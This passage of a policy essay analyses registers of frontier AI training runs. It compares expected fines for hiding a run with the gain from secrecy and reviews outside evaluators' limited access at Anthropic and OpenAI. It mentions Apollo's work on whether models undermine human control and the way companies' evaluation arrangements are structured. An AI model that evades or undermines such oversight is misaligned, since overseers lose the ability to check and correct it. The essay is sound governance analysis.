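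The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law (lead writer Scott Singer), one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the state office that receives the companies' filings. Such moves are normal in a new field, but they make it harder to find checkers with no ties to the company they check.

### What a hidden run would cost in New York

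New York's office could try to use its rulemaking power to make companies list their training runs in the disclosure statement. If it succeeded and a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue left out a 90-day run, the fine would be $90,000, at $1,000 a day. The attorney general might seek up to $1 million more for a first violation, or $3 million for a later one. The expected fine is the total multiplied by the chance that the state finds out.

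| Maximum fine | Certain detection | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine only | $90,000 | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| Daily fine plus $1 million | $1.09 million | $545,000 | $109,000 |
| Daily fine plus $3 million | $3.09 million | $1.5 million | $309,000 |

The run would cost about $140 million at the rental price used earlier. The largest fine in the table is about 2% of that, so the company could easily afford the fine. But it pays for the chips whether or not it reports the run, so a better comparison is between the fine and what the company gains by not reporting.

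Filing a short notice would not delay the run. The main gain from silence is that a leak from the register cannot warn a rival, who might then hurry and wipe out a few weeks' lead. For the company in the example:

- $2 billion a year is about $38 million a week
- if the new model raises revenue by 20%, a three-week lead is worth 3 × 0.2 × $38 million ≈ $23 million
- if filing carries a 5% risk of losing that lead, it costs the company about $1.2 million on average

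On these numbers, a company interested only in money would hide its first run even if it knew the state would catch it. The 20% and the 5% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the risk of losing the lead were 0.5%, filing would cost about $115,000 on average, roughly the same as the expected fine for a first violation with a 10% chance of detection. A government can therefore improve compliance by keeping the register secure as well as by raising fines.

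New York's legislature originally passed much higher caps, of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million, still slightly less than the $1.2 million that filing costs in the example. For later violations it could reach $3 million, which is more than the cost of filing. The original bill also defined large developers by computing costs of more than $100 million a year, so a laboratory with no revenue could have qualified with a single run of the size in the example.

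Europe's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $60 million for this company, or $6 million on average at the same odds. A one-week halt in sales would cost the company about $38 million, more than twelve times New York's largest fine in the table. McKernon and colleagues are therefore probably right to emphasize blocking the use of unregistered models more than fines.

Blocking the sale of an unregistered model has no effect if the company never meant to sell it. A government could instead suspend the company's other products until it registered the model. That would be a severe penalty for failing to register. It would not affect a laboratory with nothing on the market, but most of the companies with the most capable internal models have products that could be suspended.

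### Why companies might report anyway

The calculation leaves out most of the consequences a well-known company faces for breaking the law. Suppose that being caught also cost the company 1% of a year's revenue, because some customers left or an engineer joined a rival. That is $20 million, or $2 million on average with a 10% chance of detection. Added to the fine, this exceeds the $1.2 million cost of filing, so even fairly small damage to the company's reputation is enough to reverse the result.

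Regulators would also deal repeatedly with perhaps a dozen companies. A company that lied about a run would face the same officials again within months, and it would have to trust everyone who had worked on the run to stay quiet. This view has some support in medicine, where drug companies posted their overdue results more often than universities did, although DeVito and colleagues could not find any fines.

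Companies can have reason to disclose information to investors that officials have not asked for. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. A company that misleads investors when it sells shares risks expensive lawsuits, so it has a strong reason to disclose anything important. This check applies only to companies raising money from the public, and their securities filings need not list training runs.

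Several developers have also let outsiders examine their internal systems when no law required it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. xAI, which carried out the largest run in Epoch AI's count, did not take part, though METR may not have asked it to.

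The optimistic case is convincing for companies that governments already know, which would probably report most of their runs even with New York's fines. It is much less convincing for a company in financial trouble or one that nobody has heard of, since an unknown company has little reputation to lose. It also depends on companies describing their work accurately, and the evaluators' experience in 2026 gives some reason for caution about that.

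### What outside evaluators learned at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument about catastrophic risk from AI automating research, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version in the ways its review anticipated. An outside reviewer may therefore be able to influence what the public sees.

The disagreement over the August report concerned one number. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave the company's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading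 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at double the earlier pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence was defensible but understated how close the company was. A developer that estimated a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations could leave a similar impression in a register.

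METR found this by comparing the public report with the private one, much as a reader of ClinicalTrials.gov compares a paper with the outcome the researchers registered. Only someone with access to the private version could have made the comparison. METR published its review on 5 November, about three months after the report, which is long enough for a 90-day training run to start and finish.

METR had unusually good access for its review. Brinsa writes that from 12 August to 29 October it received test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. It also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. For a model that the company never released, that date is close to what a registry entry would record, and no American law requires a developer to report it. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not try the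 unreleased models or ask to.

METR could publish its conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, and Brinsa quotes METR's view that they must do so "much more than would be ideal".

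Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not do so or redact anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that, under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and the company cannot block their reports. Anthropic can still insist on redacting some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

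### The narrower terms at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involving the research groups METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

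Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve each staff member. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The worst term for anyone hoping to learn about unannounced models is a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce can study such a model and send its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but its public report can discuss only released models. The ban may protect real secrets, but it also means the public will learn the least about the models that are already the hardest to find out about.

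Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

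Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem fair. The pilot illustrates what voluntary access can achieve and how easily the company granting it can change the terms.

Evaluators also answer the questions set in their agreements, and none of these pilots seems to include a search for unregistered runs. Their full findings don't automatically go to the government either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. A confidential register would at least give officials the basic facts about each model without a subpoena.

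### Can a confidential register do a public one's work?

The Oxford group that counted missing results on ClinicalTrials.gov needed no special powers because anyone could download the register. If the register had been confidential, the FDA could still have made the same count, but no one outside the agency would have known whether it had tried.

Trade secrets make the case for confidentiality stronger in AI than in medicine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in explaining why the company relies on evaluators, gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish for commercial reasons. A central register would also put every leading developer's plans in one place, where foreign spies would look for them. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want the register to have strong protection against hackers.

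Good security is possible, at least on a small scale. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, even when discussing which company made it. A government could also store its entries under codenames and keep the list of real names on a separate system. The simplest protection is to collect less information. Someone who stole a European-style notice would learn roughly how large a run was, but not how to repeat it.

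Companies also change their minds about what must stay secret. Within a month of METR's redacted assessment, Kaplan had published a curve that revealed three unreleased Anthropic models. The company evidently decided that it didn't need to keep their existence secret, or that making a point was more important.

### Publishing less, or publishing later

A regulator could publish only the developer's name, the quarter in which the run began and its rough size, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27 operations". OpenAI's rivals would learn very little from this, since they already assume that it is training something large. An employee who had worked on a run could check whether it was listed, and a researcher who estimated the size of a new model could look for the matching entry. A newcomer would lose more, because its rivals might not know that it was competing with them. But the newcomer is the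 company the government is least likely to know about, so exempting it would defeat much of the purpose.

A publication delay would help the newcomer. Under the one-year delay suggested earlier, a three-week lead would end long before anyone read the entry. The right delay depends on how quickly secrets lose their value. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. If that pace holds across the industry, six months may now protect a trade secret about as well as a year used to.

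The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its entry on the day it registers, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, and changing one word produces a completely different code. When the regulator releases the entry a year later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the developer wrote the entry before the run and has not altered it since. Because entries are short, a rival could test likely guesses against the code, so the developer would have to add a long random number to the text before calculating the code. Fingerprints would expose the late registration that is so common in medicine, but not a company that registered nothing and released nothing.

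To check the entries, someone has to compare the register with the company's internal records. METR has suggested that companies could share information about risks in tiers, with some of it going to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. METR also worries that disclosure rules might discourage companies from looking for risks. That is a serious objection to reporting test results but a weak one to reporting training runs, because a company already knows when it is using tens of thousands of chips for three months.

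An embedded evaluator would be well placed to compare the company's entries with its chip schedules and the dates on which staff received each model. The regulator could give the evaluator the entries, and the evaluator would then publish one sentence saying whether the list was complete. This sentence would contain no trade secrets, so the company would have little excuse to redact it. OpenAI would have to relax its ban on publishing results about internal-only models, or at least let the evaluator send its answer to the regulator.
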